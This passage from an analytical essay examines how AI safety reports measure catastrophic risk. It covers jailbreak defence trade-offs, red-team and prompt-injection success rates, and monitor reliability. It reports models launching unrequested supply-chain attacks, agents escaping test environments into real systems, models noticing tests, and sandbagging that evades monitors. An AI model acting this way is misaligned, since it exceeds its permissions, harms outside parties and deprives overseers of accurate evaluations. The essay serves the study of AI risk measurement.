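| No new defence | 0.19% | 0.2% |
| Concentrate on role-play | 0.019% | 0.1% |
| Defend against both | 0.05% | 0.05% |

If attackers keep their habits, concentrating the defense on role-play reduces their success rate by a factor of ten and is clearly the better choice. If they all switch to code, concentrating on role-play only halves the rate, and defending against both methods is twice as good. A developer who relied on past frequencies would have defended against the most likely method and led attackers to switch to the other.

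Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of how to defend several sites with limited resources. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the greatest effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to some measure of each site's importance or risk.

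Someone on Ezell's side could answer that a competent analyst would predict the switch to code and adjust the probabilities. Brown and Cox give an example where this is harder. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Since plan B looks better for the attacker, the defender might expect it and defend only against that plan.

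But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. With 60% probability it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to plan A, which still has a 30% chance. Defending only against plan B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Defending against both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the attacker would act on different ones. If the attacker could research both plans, the chance of any attack would fall to 72%, because the attacker would sometimes learn that neither plan would work. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn has only a range of possible probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means making the choice whose worst-case expected loss within that range is smallest.

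Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another of their examples, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but skilled attackers had made most of the type A attacks and unskilled attackers most of the type B ones. Both groups did better with B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and unskilled attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. Strengthening the defences against A could therefore push both groups towards B. A developer could make the same mistake with red-team records if the best testers all preferred one kind of attack.

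Brown and Cox object to assigning a probability to an attack without working out what the attacker might know when deciding. They don't claim that attackers are impossible to model, so the disagreement is partly about whether one number can replace this analysis. Their examples show that relying on one number can lead to the wrong decision even when every estimate is accurate.

Game theory replaces the assumed probability with a calculation of the attacker's best response. Zhuang and Bier (2007) used this approach to divide a budget between terrorism and natural disasters. They noted that the usual policy of preparing for all hazards together doesn't explicitly account for how terrorists will respond. In the role-play example, a game-theoretic analysis would use the right-hand column of the table, since it assumes that attackers find the better method. But the analyst has to specify what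 attackers want and know, and defenders are often unsure about both.

Adversarial risk analysis allows for that uncertainty. The defender describes a range of possible attackers with different aims, knowledge and resources, works out what each would do, and counts how often each attack comes up. The result is a probability of attack, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, but one that changes with the defences. In the role-play example, suppose some attackers switch to code after the developer concentrates on role-play, and the rest attack as before. Concentrating on role-play is then the better choice only if fewer than about 38% switch, so the developer only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below that threshold.

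The attacker success probability is based on the best method available within the attacker's budget, so it doesn't require guessing which method an attacker will choose. It still requires a judgement about who the attackers are, including how many will try and whether one has a much larger budget, which the model doesn't determine. If each attacker has at most a one-in-a-million chance and 10,000 try in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 1%.

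Brown and Cox mention that the US military tests infrastructure against the worst attack an adversary is capable of, without guessing how likely the adversary is to attempt it. A developer who did the same for the model with the hash condition would have to decide whether anyone who could read the weights could also get hold of a million machines.

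## Which quantity do safety reports measure now?

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity. Most of its safety results are either failure rates on inputs testers chose or the outcomes of searches by attackers, and none is a claim that no catastrophic input exists.

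| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Where the inputs came from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refused 97.3% of attempts to get high-risk biological help | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts aimed at earlier models | Average-case rate |
| 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | Past tasks of OpenAI's own staff, replayed with Astra | Average-case rate |
| 8.5% chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts | 1,810 attacks hidden in material the model reads | Attackers' success within a budget |
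| No qualifying jailbreak | Four private red-teaming organisations | Outcome of a search |

### Rates on inputs that testers chose

The 97.3% comes from prompts that other AI models wrote to get past earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI warns that results on these prompts don't represent real traffic. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the same prompts, but that doesn't mean it gave dangerous answers to 94% of the biology questions people asked it.

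The gap between the two models is also hard to interpret. The attackers were trying to defeat older models, whereas an attacker today would look for prompts that work on Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which tests whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but that attacker also targeted older models. OpenAI also ran the test without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in its products, so 2.7% isn't the public system's failure rate even on these prompts.

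A simulated deployment comes closest to measuring a catastrophe rate. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra produce that turn. Another AI model imitated the tools Astra tried to use. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and grade 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received any at grade 4.

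There were no grade-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about one in 18,000. At a billion tasks a day, this result is compatible with up to about 55,000 such actions daily. Confirming a rate low enough to keep the chance of even one such action in a year to 1% would take about two billion times as many tasks.

Even this bound holds only if the tasks resemble later use. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because customers' tasks differ from those of its staff. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Because Astra produced only the last turn, the simulation can't show what it would have done if it had worked on a long task from the start.

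The bound also holds only if the monitor is reliable. OpenAI's monitor evaluates the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If the monitor caught all of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only half of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in tests that score its actions directly. But hidden misbehaviour is a real problem for the monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a coding benchmark and avoid detection, the first layer of the production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases.

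### What does a percentage of runs show?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a more alarming result on 28 September 2026. It gave models difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and all the tools, so no real system was at risk.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the exercise. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. OpenAI gives a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs (12%), for what appears to be the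 same evaluation. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting an attack.

Either percentage is strong evidence for an existence claim. If an unrequested supply-chain attack counted as a catastrophe, there would be inputs on which Astra without its classifiers had a probability of causing catastrophe millions of times higher than the 10⁻⁸ threshold used earlier.

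The percentage is much weaker evidence about deployment, where the rate of attacks also depends on how often similar situations arise. Suppose an assistant handles a billion tasks a day and behaves as Astra did at AISI. If one task in a billion resembles the test, it will carry out about two attacks a week. If one in a million does, it will carry out about 292 a day. AISI's result would be 29.2% in both cases. The classifiers would stop an unknown share of these attacks.

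The count also depends on details of the scenario. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, it fell about 30-fold, to 2 in 500 runs. Astra also often asked for permission before acting. In real use a person might have said no, but in the test Astra received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement.

Results like these don't even rank models reliably. OpenAI's own test of unauthorised attacks used very hard hacking problems with an easier, forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra therefore looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test and much more dangerous in AISI's. A developer would need to know which kind of situation is more common in deployment to tell which result matters more.

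AISI's main reservation about its result was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It may have attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake. But both a model and its testers can be wrong about whether targets are fake.

In July 2026, AISI ran a different cybersecurity exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. OpenAI explains that the agents had permission to attack only simulated networks, but AISI had given them live internet access to download tools. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

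In two other disclosures that month, tests reached real systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that attacks only systems it believes are simulated can therefore attack a real one by mistake.

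Tests can also be harsher than ordinary use. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model in AISI's July exercise was commercially available in the configuration tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. A failure rate therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a developer who changes the safeguards has to measure it again.

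Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 result from a simulated company network with strong defences. In every completed run, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the network's research systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Even this consistent result measures only ability, not how often a model would attack unprompted, because the testers had asked for the attack.

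The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the result does make a jailbreak more serious, because someone who gets past such a model's safeguards gains a much more capable tool.

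### When a search finds nothing

Other tests let attackers keep trying. In one OpenAI test, automated attackers adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This measures attacker success probability for those particular attackers.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, took a similar measurement for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over many scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance after 100 attempts depends on how the risk is spread across scenarios. If every attempt in every scenario is equally likely to succeed, Astra's 8.5% grows to about 45%. If attacks succeed immediately in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, it stays at 8.5%. Gray Swan also estimated the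 chances for one and ten attempts, which helps to distinguish these cases, but only for the 1,810 attacks in its collection.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI says they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model much less capable, so one that badly impaired the model might not have counted.

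OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and much of the internal testing was done with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. If OpenAI had published only the outside organisations' accurate result of "none found", readers might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

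OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion itself. It thinks universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, probably exist for any deep learning model. It says it aims for attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover one. A week after publishing the card, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Safety reports can measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, at least for particular testers. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government release from December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system in some way.

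Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, show how the outcome can change as people keep searching for jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded version of Claude. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public, with eight questions. After an estimated 3,700 hours of combined effort, four people had got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

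If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours after 3,000 hours without one. The public test found one in 3,700 hours, which is within that bound, although the two systems differed. The earlier result made it unlikely that a typical participant could break the system in an afternoon, but it did not rule out a weakness that a crowd could find in a week.

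### What do developers promise?

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". To apply this definition using a catastrophe rate, a developer has to decide what probability is acceptable and which inputs or attackers the context includes. Developers' public standards usually describe the attackers more clearly than the probability.

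OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the Astra card, OpenAI summarises the framework's standard as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk and potential for harm". This doesn't specify a tolerable probability of harm, so two readers could accept every figure in the card and still disagree by a factor of a million about what probability is low enough.

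The card is more specific about attackers. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI considers lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. For cyberattacks, it considers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. It doesn't publish a number of hours or queries for each group, so readers can't calculate an attacker's probability of success from the list. OpenAI's more detailed internal report may contain unpublished figures.

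OpenAI's capability thresholds use a different kind of existence claim. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches that level, but the definition sets no maximum failure rate for those safeguards.

OpenAI also assesses harm over a series of requests. It is less concerned about a single biological answer getting past one layer of protection, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and each request has a 2.7% chance of getting through, which is the failure rate on the fixed set of high-risk biological prompts. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten requests get through on the first try is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

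But the attacker can repeat each request until it works, which takes about 370 attempts in total. With a reliable universal jailbreak, ten attempts could be enough. The protection therefore depends heavily on noticing repeated attempts and stopping the attacker. OpenAI reviews and bans suspicious accounts, but the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how well these measures work.

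Anthropic's public wording also doesn't specify a probability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats the company's judgement that another model, Claude Fable 5, poses "very low alignment risk". One chance in a hundred and one in a million could both fit that description. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, quotes similar language from Anthropic's policy at the time, which required an explanation of how the company had reduced certain risks "to acceptable levels". It also quotes a Google DeepMind rule that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council must approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, but the rule doesn't specify how much risk they may accept.

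Developers can set conditions for training in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a pause in some frontier training while OpenAI strengthened network isolation, monitoring and its alignment thresholds. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August 2026 under new safety and security requirements. Conditions like these are more practical than a tolerated probability because staff can check directly whether, for example, a network is isolated. But a developer who meets every condition still doesn't know how far the risk has fallen.
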